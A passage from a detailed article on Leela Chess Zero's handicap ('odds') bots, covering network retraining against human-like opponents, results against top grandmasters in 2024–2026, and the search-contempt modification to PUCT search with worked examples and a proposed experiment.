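| Leela's score at 3'+2" | 1.5 from 6 | 8 from 10 |
| Leela's score at 3'+1" | 1.5 from 2 | not played |
| Total | 3 from 10 | 9.5 from 14 |

At 3'+2", the only time control the matches have in common, Leela's score rose from 25% to 80%, a gain of about 430 Elo. The size of the gain is very uncertain because there were so few games, but the difference between the scores is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that other top grandmasters tried the bot afterwards, mostly at 3'+2", with similar results.

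More computing power is unlikely to explain the difference. Navara's opponent ran on four high-end graphics cards, while Kaufman described even the 10'+5" games with Liang as bullet chess for Leela. Navara's thorough preparation may explain part of the difference.

The new network still had trouble at slower time controls. Before the Liang match, an anonymous grandmaster from Israel had drawn 4.5–4.5 with it at 15'+5", by Uri Blass's count. Leela's much better score against Lenderman, at an even slower time control, may therefore be partly due to how fast he played.

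The queen-odds bot got its own network in November 2024. In July 2025 Kaufman confirmed in the thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025) that this was the network in the public LeelaQueenOdds repository, released on 13 November. The bot had just replaced it with one by Mcgowan and the contributor Naca Fox. Straight after that change, it played four games at 3'+0" against Jaan Ehlvest, then 63 and rated 2532, to whom Rybka had given a single pawn in 2007. Starting without its queen, Leela won three and lost one. Ehlvest blamed his losses mainly on moving faster than he needed to. The search had also changed by then, so the result does not measure the network alone.

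### How far the training carried over

Before retraining, Leela's play became much worse as the team removed more material, especially bishops. The Leela Chess Zero team reports that the ordinary networks seemed to play as if the missing bishops were still there, and neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence caused. With the new network, the team could offer 21 handicaps with Leela as White, from one knight to the queen and both rooks. Most had never been starting positions in the network's training.

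In early 2024, the bot that gave a queen for a knight performed more than 400 Elo better than the bot that gave a whole queen. The team counts the difference between these handicaps as three points of material. After retraining the network, the team estimated that each point given up lowered performance by about 70 Elo, or 210 for three points. If both estimates are right, the new network lost only about half as much Elo from giving up the same extra material. Both estimates are rough, however, and the bots faced different opponents.

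The team had already noticed that the best contempt settings for larger handicaps were close to those for knight odds. It concluded that, whatever the handicap, the main task was to play a reasonable opening and avoid forced exchanges. A network that learns to do this when a knight down should also be useful when a rook down.

In November 2024 the rook-odds bot switched from the knight-odds network to one trained specifically for rook odds. Replying to Blass (2024) in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, Kaufman wrote that the new network was "not a lot stronger" at rook odds than the old one. He expected its main advantage to be fewer draws. Within about a day it had played more than 50 games against people with Lichess ratings above 2400. It lost one, to the grandmaster Jon Ludvig Hammer, and drew two.

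LKO4, a single network that Marcus98 trained in late 2024, has since replaced these separate ones. It handles knight, bishop and rook odds, as well as knight odds in Chess960 (Fischer Random). Kaufman wrote for Leela Chess Zero in December 2025 that no newer network had surpassed LKO4, although other contributors had tried. Its training included knight and rook odds, so its success at those is not evidence of transfer. Its success at bishop odds and in Chess960 is better evidence, because the team's descriptions of its training mention neither.

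Fischer Random even seems to favour the bot. Kaufman estimates that a person needs to be about 100 Elo stronger to break even than in standard chess at the same odds. Losing their opening knowledge apparently weakens people's play more than the unfamiliar positions weaken the network's.

Two-rook odds are the clearest failure, because Leela does much worse at them than at queen odds even though the two handicaps are almost the same size on Kaufman's scale. Leela has a dedicated network for queen odds, and Kaufman suggested that the result might change once someone trains one for two-rook odds. But losing the second rook may also weaken Leela more than losing the first, which a scale of fixed piece values doesn't account for.

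Using these values to judge the network is also somewhat circular. Kaufman believes that the bots have shown quite accurately what each piece is worth in the initial position. But if a network has trained on games a rook down but not two rooks down, its results will understate the value of one rook and overstate the value of two. The estimates then partly reflect which handicaps the team chose for training.

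The queen-for-knight bot gives the opposite impression. It uses a network that Naca Fox trained for rook odds rather than one of its own. Leela Chess Zero reports that in a prize challenge in March 2026, the bot scored over 86% in its first 300 games against strong opponents, including international masters and a grandmaster, at 3'+0" and similar speeds. Kaufman estimated its Lichess blitz performance at about 2400 in October 2024 and suggested 2800 after the challenge. Improvements to the search account for an unknown part of that gain.

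Kaufman estimated that two-knight odds were a slightly larger handicap than queen for knight. He credited a dedicated network for the two-knight bot's results being almost as good as the queen-for-knight bot's. But Kacper Drozdowski, an international master with a Lichess blitz rating above 2900, had beaten Leela convincingly at two-knight odds in test games at 3'+1", which he had not managed at queen for knight.

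### Positions, opponents and everything else

Retraining changed both Leela's starting position and its opponent. The network learned from games in which White had no knight and Black played like a person, and the match results do not show which change mattered. They therefore do not establish that Leela used to play badly a knight down because it had rarely seen such positions.

The opening book and the engine's settings changed along with the network. Marcogio9 names better openings as one of the main aims of the retraining. Kaufman, who wrote the opening book, updated it for the Liang match. By January 2025 he was choosing its moves according to the odds network's preferences and its results against people. He also retunes the settings for each new network and handicap. The gain between the Navara and Liang matches therefore came from several changes, of which the new network was probably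 the most important.

Some of the evidence suggests that the opponent mattered more. Contempt had already helped Leela at odds without any new training. The retrained network no longer depends on contempt to recognise positions that are difficult for people, so it has evidently learned at least part of the same correction. In his discussion of Kaissa's rook move, Kaufman also says the bots maximise their chance of a win or draw against a person of about the level the handicap implies.

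Because of this assumed level, the network will accept a repetition worth 0.5 when its predicted score is 0.4, even against someone so weak that it would really have scored 0.8 by playing on. At the tournament in Jerusalem in late 2025, the rook-odds bot's performance rating was 2321 over all 31 games but 2417 against titled players. Kaufman's explanation was that Leela often allows early draws by repetition when the opening goes well for its opponent. Weaker players accept these draws, while stronger ones play on and may lose.

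The problems with missing bishops suggest that the positions matter, not just the opponents. If a network overlooks weaknesses on squares that a bishop would normally guard, it misjudges the board against any opponent. Leela's trouble at two-rook odds may be a similar problem. But a dedicated network could help with either the positions or the opponents, because the handicap also determines which opponents give Leela a close game. Someone who breaks even at queen odds is much weaker than someone who breaks even at knight odds, and the team tests its networks against human-like bots of suitable strength.

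The first rook-odds network, which brought a small gain, offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because its training changed the missing piece but kept the general method of playing against human-like networks. If practice with the exact starting position were the main cause of the improvement, this network should have been clearly better at rook odds than one trained at knight odds.

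### Whether it works against other engines

Changing the opponent is one way to tell the two explanations apart. In July 2025, after Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match at rook odds, forum member M Ansari wrote that the bot played the trickiest move rather than the strongest. He doubted that this would work as well against other engines, but Kaufman disagreed.

Kaufman gave no scores for games against traditional engines. His strongest evidence came from games against bots trained on human games, but this evidence cannot settle the dispute because those bots make much the same kinds of mistakes as people. He had found little difference between giving odds to a person rated 2500 and giving them to a bot of equal strength in normal chess. This partly answers Blass's doubts about testing an odds network without people. It also means a network could do well in the tests by learning habits that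 its training partners share with the test bots. The games against Lenderman and Liang are a more independent check.

Graham Laight, another member of the forum, reasoned that if Kaufman was right, an engine known to be stronger than the engine it was playing could choose the most complicated of several roughly equal moves and win games that would otherwise be drawn. He suggested keeping as many pieces on the board as possible, or training a separate network to estimate complexity. On this view, the odds networks learned a general method for beating weaker players, only part of which depends on human psychology.

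Ansari and Kaufman could both be partly right. Avoiding piece trades should help against any opponent, while a trap that depends on a natural-looking human mistake should fail against an engine that calculates the refutation. By the time the two discussed this, the bots also had a new search method, so even a full set of results against engines would not have isolated the effect of training.

### The comparison that would separate the causes

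Changing only the starting position or only the opponent hardly works in training, because the games are too one-sided for the network's value estimate to learn much from them. If Leela plays a knight down against a copy of itself, it loses almost every game. At the draw rate in Komodo's games against its own earlier version, 400,000 games would contain about 3,000 draws and hardly any wins. If Leela instead plays a human-like network with all its pieces, it wins almost every game. Close games require both a bad position and a weaker opponent, which is a practical reason why the team changed both.

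A fair comparison would therefore keep the games close and vary the type of position and the type of opponent. Starting from one Leela network, researchers could train four versions on the same number of games:

| Version | Training positions | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| A | knight missing from the start | human-like network |
| B | knight missing from the start | Leela with very few nodes |
| C | equally bad positions from ordinary games | human-like network |
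| D | equally bad positions from ordinary games | Leela with very few nodes |

They would adjust the opponents' strength so that all four versions scored about the same in training. For B and D they could do this by varying the amount of search, as in KataGo's uneven games. All four versions would then give knight odds without contempt, using the same node limit and opening book. The original network would also give knight odds, with its best contempt setting.

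If A did much better than C, practice with a missing knight would matter. If A did much better than B, the human character of the opponent's mistakes would matter, not only the opponent's weakness. Each version would have to play human-like bots not used in its training, and also a traditional engine slowed down to a similar level. If A's lead over B disappeared against the traditional engine, Ansari's explanation would account for it. If all four versions were about equal and all beat the original network, practice in bad positions against weaker opponents would be enough, even without a missing knight or human-like errors.

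Such a test would not need grandmasters. With about 600 games for each version against each opponent, a difference of 50 Elo would be roughly three times its standard error. Generating the 100,000 or more training games for each version would take much longer, but the team has done that several times. The published comparisons are between complete versions of the bot, each with its own network, opening book and settings.

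## Why deeper search made odds play worse, and the 2025 remedy

Even after retraining, Leela played worse at odds if it searched for too long. Extra nodes helped at first, as they do in normal chess. Past a certain point, Joshi writes, Leela began to play more like the engines that are strongest in level games, which are weaker at giving odds. The team therefore limited the search to about 800 nodes per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

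Even 20,000 nodes took only about a second. When Joel Benjamin played Leela at knight odds in January 2025, a forum member called Jouni objected that Benjamin was also getting time odds of about 100 to 1. Kaufman replied that more time would have made Leela play worse, because deeper search "just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless", so it picks the move that would hold out longest against Stockfish. If it searches only a little deeper than its opponent, it will still try moves that work against a person but fail against an engine. The node limit is lower at queen odds because the game is even only against a much weaker opponent.

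Kaufman had tested different node limits for knight odds against bots trained to play like grandmasters in fast games. The best result came at 15,000 nodes, but the team chose 20,000 because it thought too many nodes were safer than too few. The team raised the limit to 30,000 after a poor first day against Benjamin, who had much more time to think than players have in those fast games. By the end of January, the knight-odds bot had lost only two of nearly 1,700 games since the change, not counting three it lost on time because of technical trouble.

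Kaufman did not know why 30,000 nodes seemed better against people when half as many had done better in the tests. Most of the games against people at 30,000 nodes were casual, and nobody played a matching set at the old limit, so the best limit for human opponents remained uncertain.

According to the Leela Chess Zero project, a low limit also let one graphics card handle more games at once, because the odds network needed fewer nodes to find reasonable moves than the earlier version with contempt.

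### How more visits strengthen the imagined opponent

Programmers call Leela's rule for distributing visits PUCT. At each position in the tree, the next visit goes to the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, as seen by the side to move. P is the move's policy probability, n is its number of visits, and N is the total number of visits to the position. In Leela Chess Zero, the constant c defaults to 3 and grows with the number of visits.

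An untried move has no Q yet, so the program has to assume one. AlphaZero used 0, the value of a draw. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, Leela takes the value of the current position and subtracts some amount. If a side is losing and its position is worth −0.6, assuming 0 would make every untried move look better than the moves already examined, and the search would waste visits on them.

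A small example shows how this rule turns against a trap as the visits add up. Suppose Leela, as White, makes a tricky move and Black has two replies:

- The natural reply has a policy probability of 0.8 and leaves Black slightly worse, at −0.1.
- The refutation has a policy probability of 0.2 and leaves Black close to winning, at +0.8.

Let c be 2 and, for simplicity, count untried moves as 0. The natural reply gets the first three visits. Its total is then −0.1 + 2 × 0.8 × √3 / 4 = 0.59, while the refutation's is 2 × 0.2 × √3 = 0.69. The refutation therefore gets the fourth visit, which reveals its value of +0.8, and so it gets the fifth as well. If the two values stay the same, the search continues like this:

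| Visits to the position | Natural reply | Refutation | Value of the tricky move for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | −0.26 |
| 100 | 16 | 84 | −0.66 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 945 | −0.75 |

The last column averages Leela's results after the two replies, +0.1 and −0.8, weighted by visits. In effect, this amounts to assuming that Black makes the mistake 60% of the time after five visits, 16% after 100 and 5.5% after 1,000. The longer Leela searches the same position, the stronger the opponent it assumes.

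Suppose Leela also has a quiet move worth −0.5 whatever Black does. The tricky move is better if Black goes wrong more than one time in three. A person might well go wrong that often, but the search has already dropped that possibility by the hundredth visit. Retraining can only delay this, because the bonus shrinks with each visit and the difference in Q eventually determines the choice.

### Freezing the opponent's replies

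In Kaufman's thread on the Benjamin match, Uri Blass argued that a search must be wrong if it judges every move to be losing while the engine wins in practice. He thought it should assign probabilities to the opponent's moves and calculate the expected result. Kaufman agreed, but said nobody had found a better search for odds games. He speculated that an alpha-beta engine such as Stockfish, with a network trained for odds, might have a steadier evaluation as it searched deeper, although it would still assume that the opponent would play the best moves.

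Later that day, 30 January 2025, Caleb Bash pointed the thread to new code for a modified search. Its author reported better results at queen odds with 20,000 nodes, though from only a few games. The author was Ameya Joshi, an independent researcher, whose paper on the method, called search-contempt, followed in April. It works like this:

1. On Leela's own turns in the tree, the search uses PUCT throughout.
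2. On the opponent's turns, it also uses PUCT until the position has received a set number of visits.
3. At that point the program stores how many visits each reply has received, and freezes those numbers.
4. Each later visit picks a reply at random in proportion to the frozen numbers, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.

Joshi calls the last step Thompson sampling. Each position where the opponent is to move has its own frozen numbers, and it uses PUCT until it reaches the visit limit. If the limit is higher than the total number of nodes, the whole search is ordinary PUCT.

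In the example above, a limit of five visits fixes the ratio at three visits to the natural reply for every two to the refutation. If the search continues to 1,000 visits, about 600 go to the natural reply and 400 to the refutation. The tricky move keeps its value of −0.26, so Leela rates it above the quiet move.

The extra visits still improve Leela's play by refining the estimated value of each reply, but they no longer change how often Black is assumed to play it. About 600 of them go to the position after the natural reply, compared with 55 under PUCT. If they uncover a stronger continuation that raises Leela's result there from +0.1 to +0.4, the tricky move's value rises to 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.08. If they show that the natural reply was fine for Black, the tricky move's value falls.

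*Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, which Joshi wrote under the username amjshl to accompany the code, describes the limit as roughly the number of nodes the odds-receiver searches. It recommends a higher limit against stronger opponents and suggests 28 for queen odds. At that setting, the search models the opponent as a player who examines 28 nodes with Leela's network and chooses among the replies in proportion to their visits.

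WDL contempt lets PUCT choose the opponent's replies, whereas search-contempt changes how they are chosen, much as opponent-model search does. Search-contempt might have saved Kaissa's rook. The king move was better if Duchess had more than a 5% chance of missing the queen sacrifice. If only one of Duchess's first 28 visits had gone to the sacrifice, search-contempt would have kept that chance at 96% for the rest of the search.

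### The queen-odds experiment

Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Nodes per move | Win percentage with PUCT | Win percentage with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

PUCT played best at 800 nodes, the limit the team already used, and had lost most of its gain by 20,000 nodes. Search-contempt improved with each increase in nodes and did better than PUCT at every node count. At 800 nodes, search-contempt needed about as much computation as PUCT, so extra computation does not explain its advantage there.

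The opponent stayed the same throughout, but Joshi does not say what it was. The paper also leaves out the number of games, the search-contempt limit and whether a draw counted towards the win percentage. If the opponent chose its moves by a short search with a similar network, it would resemble the opponent that search-contempt assumes, and the method would do unusually well.

The number of games matters most for the drop in PUCT's results. If each figure came from 100 games, the fall from 35% to 25% would be only about 1.5 standard errors, and reaching two would take about 170 games per figure. Search-contempt's lead at 20,000 nodes would be more than nine standard errors even with 100 games. Kaufman's separate tests at knight odds make PUCT's drop more credible, since results there also peaked at a certain number of nodes.

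If the percentages are treated as scores, search-contempt added about 160 Elo at 800 nodes. Its result at 20,000 nodes was about 370 Elo better than PUCT's best. Much of this larger gain comes from searching 25 times as many nodes, which PUCT could not benefit from.

The experiment tested only three node counts, none above 20,000, and only at queen odds. That is too little to support the claim in the notes to the code that more search will always help, whatever the fixed limit.

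### Search-contempt in the Lichess bots

The four standard odds bots switched to the new search on 27 February 2025. Kaufman (2025), in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots*, reports substantial gains at all four handicaps in games against other bots, but says it was not yet known how much the change would help against people. Joshi later estimated the gain against people online at about 150 Elo, having given a range of 100 to 200 in an earlier write-up.

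That is much less than the 370 Elo in the experiment, but the two figures measure different things. The online gain covers several handicaps, and the knight and rook bots had already been using thousands of nodes per move. People also adapt to a bot after a few games, while a fixed opponent does not. Joshi doesn't explain how the online figure was calculated, and the opponents and time controls on Lichess vary from week to week.

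In April 2025 M Ansari noticed that the queen-odds bot occasionally made one-move blunders, sometimes straight after the opening. He suspected that too many games were sharing the computer. In Restrepo's thread, Kaufman thought the likelier cause was the limit on the opponent's nodes, then set at 40 to match the estimated level of a fair opponent at queen odds. A low limit can freeze the weights on the opponent's replies while the refutation's weight is still small, so Leela may play a move that loses to an obvious reply. Kaufman also asked which colour Leela had been playing, since its network had been trained only as White.

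The right limit depends on who is playing and how much time they have. Blass (2025), in *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way*, guessed that people who break even at one minute plus one second make more one-move blunders, while those who break even at ten minutes plus ten seconds make more positional mistakes. Another forum member replied with a comment, from a YouTube account in Kaufman's name, that the bot ignores the clock and the opponent and assumes one level of play for each handicap. For queen odds, that level might be a grandmaster's in bullet, an international master's in blitz or a FIDE master's in rapid.

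Kaufman wrote in the same thread that the team could in theory train a separate network for each time control, but that the benefit would not justify the work. Blass also saw a problem with testing, since a change that helps at one time control may hurt at another, and the team had little data from slow games.

By June 2025 the rook and knight bots had moved to a faster graphics card and were searching up to 50% more nodes in about the same time. Kaufman thought they played even better as a result. Before search-contempt, he had been reluctant to raise the knight-odds limit beyond 30,000 nodes.

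Kolby Mcgowan then changed the search to reduce the blunders. He explains in Kaufman's thread on the bots' first million games that the new version divides its nodes between two kinds of visit. Some follow ordinary PUCT, which catches most of the mistakes caused by a low limit. The others sample from the frozen numbers, and their share grows as the search continues.

Mcgowan says that this search still "refutes itself" eventually and stops looking for tricks. This may be because the ordinary visits keep moving towards the opponent's best reply. The problem that search-contempt was meant to solve has therefore come back in a milder form, at least in the version the bots use. One possible fix, taken from an attack on the Go program KataGo, is to have a human-like network run its own small search on each of the opponent's turns, without access to what the main search has found.

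Another change lets Leela search more once its position is no longer objectively lost. After the opponent has let Leela equalise, a failed trick can turn a draw back into a loss, so careful play matters more. Kaufman had suggested the change during the Benjamin discussion, and a contributor called Borg had added it by December 2025.

The Leela Chess Zero project reported that month that the search had improved greatly and quickly, while work on new networks for rook odds had stalled. Kaufman hoped that adjusting the search-contempt limit would help about as much as the extra nodes had, but he gave no Elo figure for either.

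### A move that needs a weak reply

Joshi also tried search-contempt in normal chess, with Leela playing itself at 1,000 nodes per move. In one game with a limit of five, White could have kept a level position by moving a rook to d1. PUCT preferred that move, but search-contempt chose a move to d6.

The raw network evaluated the position after d6 at 0.004, almost exactly level, which corresponds to an expected score of 50% for White. Deeper search showed that White was losing, with an evaluation of −0.82, or 9%. The raw network's evaluation did not drop until the next position in the game, and then only to −0.34, or 33%.

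After five visits, the position still looked slightly better for White, so the program froze the mix of Black's replies before its search had found the danger. Later visits could improve the estimated value of each reply but could not shift more of Black's play towards the best one. Search-contempt therefore tends to prefer moves that leave the opponent in a position that short and long searches evaluate very differently. PUCT corrects the error during its search and avoids the move.

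Against a strong opponent, d6 was a blunder because it gave up a level position for a trick. Kaufman and Mcgowan later tried to reduce this risk in the odds bots.

With a very high limit, both sides exchanged pieces quickly and reached drawn endgames. With a limit near five, Joshi found trapped pieces, long-term sacrifices, perpetual checks and mates in the middle of the board. Based on a quick look through the games rather than a count, interesting positions seemed 20 to 30 times as common. The search avoided exchanges, as an odds-giver should, without any instruction about material.

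### A proposal for cheaper training

Joshi's main purpose was to train networks with less computation. The random moves that make self-play more decisive also lower the quality of the games. Lowering the search-contempt limit is another way to get more decisive games. They were about as common as draws with a limit between five and eight, and more than 2.5 times as common with a limit of one.

Joshi then played 100 games between the two methods, each set to produce the same share of decisive games in self-play. Search-contempt won 37, drew 46 and lost 17 against PUCT with extra randomness, a lead of 70 Elo. Its 60% score is nearly three standard errors above an even result, although the true lead could plausibly be between about 20 and 120 Elo. Both methods used settings meant for producing training games, so the result does not show that search-contempt would beat PUCT at full strength in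 normal chess.

The method still needs some randomness to stop games from repeating. It also needs separate search trees for the two players in self-play, because each tree treats the other side as the weaker player.

The proposed training would start with 1,000 visits per move and a limit of five. After about 3,000 games, the developers would train the network and choose a new limit, probably a higher one, to balance decisive games and draws. Once the limit stopped rising, they would double the visits and repeat the process. Joshi suggests that a strong network trained this way might need hundreds of thousands of games and tens of thousands of dollars, compared with 44 million games and millions of dollars for AlphaZero. The paper also suggests that such networks might be harder to exploit.

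This is only a proposal, because Joshi did not train a network this way. The estimate relies partly on the odds networks, which learned a new style from about 200,000 games. But those networks started from strong versions of Leela, so they are weak evidence of how much training a network would need from scratch. Training on positions that the network misjudges should help, at least with similar positions, as it did in Zahavy and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

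Nobody seems to have published a test of the plan since. To test it directly, someone could train two copies of the same network on equal numbers of games, one on games generated with search-contempt and the other on games generated with PUCT and randomness, then play the copies against each other using the same search.

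## Results against elite players and at long time controls, 2025 and 2026

The retrained bot had beaten Awonder Liang mainly in games with three minutes plus two seconds per move, and it did worse when people had more time. In January 2025, a month before the bots switched to search-contempt, the team arranged a much slower match, in which Joel Benjamin would play eight games at knight odds over three days, with an hour for each game plus 30 seconds per move.

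### Benjamin's eight games

Benjamin was 60, with a FIDE rating of 2473, almost 150 points below his peak. He had been IBM's grandmaster consultant when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He had practised against the odds bots in hundreds of games. At ten minutes plus three seconds per move, he had scored 94% at queen odds and 28% at rook odds. At knight odds he had one win, 14 draws and 62 losses, and the win took 129 moves. Kaufman did not think this record predicted the match, because time pressure had played a large part in many of the games.

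The original plan gave Benjamin 90 minutes per game, but he thought he would do just as well with an hour. A player who is a knight up often has several winning moves, so he expected to spend his time checking for oversights rather than looking for the best move. Leela had White in every game, and its missing knight alternated between the one on b1 and the one on g1. It played up to a dozen other games at the same time on the same graphics card.

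Benjamin won the first two games and drew the third. The team then raised the node limit, and Leela won game five and drew the other four. Benjamin led 4–3 before the last game, so he needed only a draw to win the match. He reached a winning endgame, but Leela escaped with what Kaufman called "a miracle draw", making the final score 4.5–3.5 to Benjamin. Leela began all eight games in a position that was almost certainly objectively lost, and it avoided defeat in six.

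The score corresponds to a performance rating of about 2430 for Leela, with a standard error of roughly 75 points. This is slightly better than Komodo Dragon's rating of about 2370 in its knight-odds matches with grandmasters, and Leela's opponent had more than three times as long to think. Dragon's matches were played at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move, which gives a player 25 minutes in a 60-move game, while Benjamin had 90.

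Kaufman thought Leela had struggled without the b1 knight but held its own without the g1 knight, a pattern he had also seen in Dragon's games against Wirig. In Benjamin's match, however, Leela played four games with each handicap, and its two scores differed by only half a point.

### Knight odds in blitz and bullet

On 28 January, the day after the match ended, Fabiano Caruana, then second on FIDE's rating list, played nine blitz games against the same bot at 3'+2". He had an extra knight and lost 8.5–0.5.

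The network that the team installed on 11 December had not lost any of its nearly one thousand bullet games against people. Kaufman counted 20 draws, most of them by one grandmaster. Anthony Wirig, who had beaten Dragon at knight odds in 2021 at a rapid time control, played 169 games in a single day at 3'+0" and 1'+1" without winning any. Kaufman expected him to win an occasional game against Leela too if he played it at a rapid time control.

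Totals from casual games probably overstate the bot's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, based on its author's own games at various odds, suggests two reasons. First, people who start to win regularly stop playing or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing carry on. A player like Wirig, who loses for a whole day, adds far more games to the total than someone who wins once and leaves. Second, people tend to copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse than they do against each other.

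### Nakamura's three matches

Hikaru Nakamura, who had not beaten Komodo or Dragon in his earlier odds matches, played three of the Leela bots in 2025. He drew the first match, which was played in bullet at queen odds.

That was a good result for him, given the queen-odds bot's record. At one minute per game with no increment, it had played 446 games as White against people with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000. It won 338, drew 50 and lost 58, a score of 81%. Kaufman put its performance at about 3350, level with the highest human bullet rating on the site at the time. He thought a match with Magnus Carlsen on these terms would be fair, and that perhaps only Nakamura might do better than Carlsen.

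Pablo Restrepo posted one of these games in Kaufman's thread. Leela's opponent was a FIDE master with a bullet rating of 3001. Leela castled queenside and gave up two kingside pawns for one, which cleared the g- and h-files for its rooks. Black's knight took the second pawn and then moved to f2, where it attacked a rook. Leela moved the rook to h2, then moved its bishop out of the way so that the rook attacked the knight. Black gave up the knight to double rooks on the a-file, near Leela's king.

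Leela then moved a knight to c4, attacking the queen and a rook, and won the rook for the knight. A few moves later, its rooks captured both black bishops. A pawn defended each bishop, but neither pawn could recapture because each was shielding the king from one of Leela's pieces. Black resigned on move 32. By standard piece values, Leela had won back almost all the material it started without.

Nakamura played his second match in early May, at knight odds and 3'+2". He won one game, drew two and lost 13, according to Kaufman (2025) in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) also reported the 14–2 score. Nakamura won the first game and at one point lost ten in a row. He had meant to play only three games, but after losing the second and third he wanted to continue until he won again. He did not win any of the later games.

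Nakamura's 12.5% was still better than other elite players' results. Before the match, players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version without a win, which means six or seven draws and more than 70 losses. The difference between Nakamura and the others is only a little over one standard error, so it may be luck. He also played only against the bot without its g1 knight, which Kaufman considers the harder of the two for a person.

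The match was not a full test, for several reasons. Nakamura had prepared no openings and talked to his audience while he played, although Kaufman pointed out that he regularly wins an online tournament for titled players while talking to his audience. He also resigned some games early, presumably because he wanted another win and had little interest in fighting for a draw. Kaufman guessed that Nakamura could have scored three points instead of two if he had cared only about the result.

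Guier (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, imagined a network trained in the same way as the knight-odds network to beat people with all 32 pieces on the board. Kaufman replied that the knight-odds network could already do this. He was fairly sure that with suitable settings it would win every normal game against any human, though it might allow a draw in many thousands of games. Even with the extra knight, the strong grandmaster David Paravyan played well over a hundred blitz games before his first win, and he won only a few more in hundreds of games.

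Nakamura played his third match at the end of June, again at 3'+2" but at rook odds. He had White in eight of the 14 games. He won two, drew five and lost seven, for a score of 4.5–9.5. Kaufman wrote that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose. Nakamura said he had been playing badly out of frustration after so many losses, but both of his wins came near the end. The bot had moved to a faster graphics card since May, though Kaufman thought this probably helped only modestly.

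Nakamura's deficit fell from about 340 Elo at knight odds to 130 at rook odds, so giving a rook instead of a knight reduced Leela's advantage by about 210 Elo. That is close to the 200 on Kaufman's old scale and about twice the Leela team's estimate. However, the first move in eight games and the better hardware affected this comparison in opposite directions, and the two scores differ by less than two standard errors.

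### Jerusalem, November 2025

The first classical test at rook odds took place at a chess club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Uri Blass organised it and paid part of the cost, as he had for a similar event some years earlier in which Komodo gave knight odds. Nineteen people each played two games at 90'+30". Draws as well as wins earned prize money, so the players had a reason to take every game seriously. They played under supervision, the only practical way to rule out computer help at such a slow time control.

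In the first round, 17 of them received rook odds, and two lower-rated players received two knights. Those who won at rook odds moved to knight odds for the second round, and one player who lost moved to two knights. Most players made their moves on a real board first and entered them on Lichess only when they were ready, which prevented most input errors. One player entered a wrong move when he was about to force a draw by repetition, and the organisers scored that game as a draw.

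The 17 players who received rook odds had FIDE ratings from 1900 to 2463, with an average of 2166 over the games they played. Twelve of them were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings. Two international masters, three FIDE masters and four national masters took part, but no grandmasters.

Leela Chess Zero reports that the bot won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew eight and lost five. Its performance rating was 2321, above the 2300 needed for the FIDE Master title. It played up to 12 of these games at once and spent no more time per move than in blitz.

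The format helped Leela slightly, because players who had beaten it at rook odds did not meet it again at those odds, so its second-round opponents were a little weaker on average. It won both games at knight odds, one of them against Yannay Ben Ari, the highest-rated player. At two-knight odds it won one game, drew three, one of them because of a computer crash, and lost one, for a performance rating of 1743. Kaufman thought this rating understated the bot's strength because three of the five games were against players aged 12 or 13.

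Kaufman also looked at the accuracy scores that Lichess calculates by checking each player's moves with Stockfish. Nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, while some players lost with 90% to 92%. These figures make winning look harder than it was, because accuracy depends on how much each move reduces a player's winning chances. Someone who starts a rook up and keeps a winning position throughout will almost automatically get a high score. According to Kaufman, the losses rarely involved obvious blunders. Leela usually reduced its disadvantage a little at a time until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, and then won because of the opponent's smaller errors.

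### The prize challenges of March 2026

Kaufman's next competition returned to blitz and a larger handicap. He offered $300 to the first titled player who could win a series of 30 consecutive games against the bot that gives a queen for a knight. Entrants had to play under their own names, have an online rating above 2500 and finish the 30 games within 16 hours. Leela played White, and the permitted time controls were at first 3'+0", 2'+1" and 1'+2".

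Nobody came close in the first three days, so Kaufman also allowed 3'+1". International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that time control. Grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan and Keith Arkell fell well short, as did nine international masters. Felix Xie did best of these, with 25 points to the bot's 32.

Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize on 18 March with a total score of 20–14. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, he had lost more games than he won on his first day. He said his many bullet games against the queen-odds bot had helped him.

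Xiong's 59% is a little over one standard error above an even score. The rules also allowed players several attempts, so someone of the bot's strength could expect to win eventually. Xiong's Lichess blitz rating was above 2850, and Kaufman put the bot's performance at 3'+1" at about 2860 on the same scale, so the ratings implied a roughly even match.

The next challenge began on 21 March 2026, at two-knight odds and 3'+0" only. This time the $300 would go to the first player with more points than the bot and at least ten wins, counting all of that player's games from the start. Kaufman thought the winner would probably need to have reached a FIDE rating of 2700 or be equally strong at blitz. The Leela project does not appear to have announced a winner or held another match with a grandmaster since.

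Christopher Whittington (2026), a chess programmer who had supplied opening positions for earlier odds games, objected to competitions of this kind in *Queen for Knight challenge* because people make simple oversights at bullet and blitz speeds. He asked for games of half an hour or an hour. Kaufman agreed that longer games at smaller odds would be more interesting. But titled players rarely agree to them for a small prize, and secret computer help is much harder to detect when people have time to use it. He suggested treating a strong grandmaster at 3'+1" as roughly equal to an ordinary 2200 player at 30'+10", and subtracting several hundred Elo from the bot's blitz rating to estimate its strength in slow games.

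### How much thinking time is worth

The bots make the effect of thinking time on human play unusually easy to measure, because Leela searches about the same number of nodes whether its opponent has three minutes or ninety. If people do better against it in slow games, the improvement comes from their own extra thinking.

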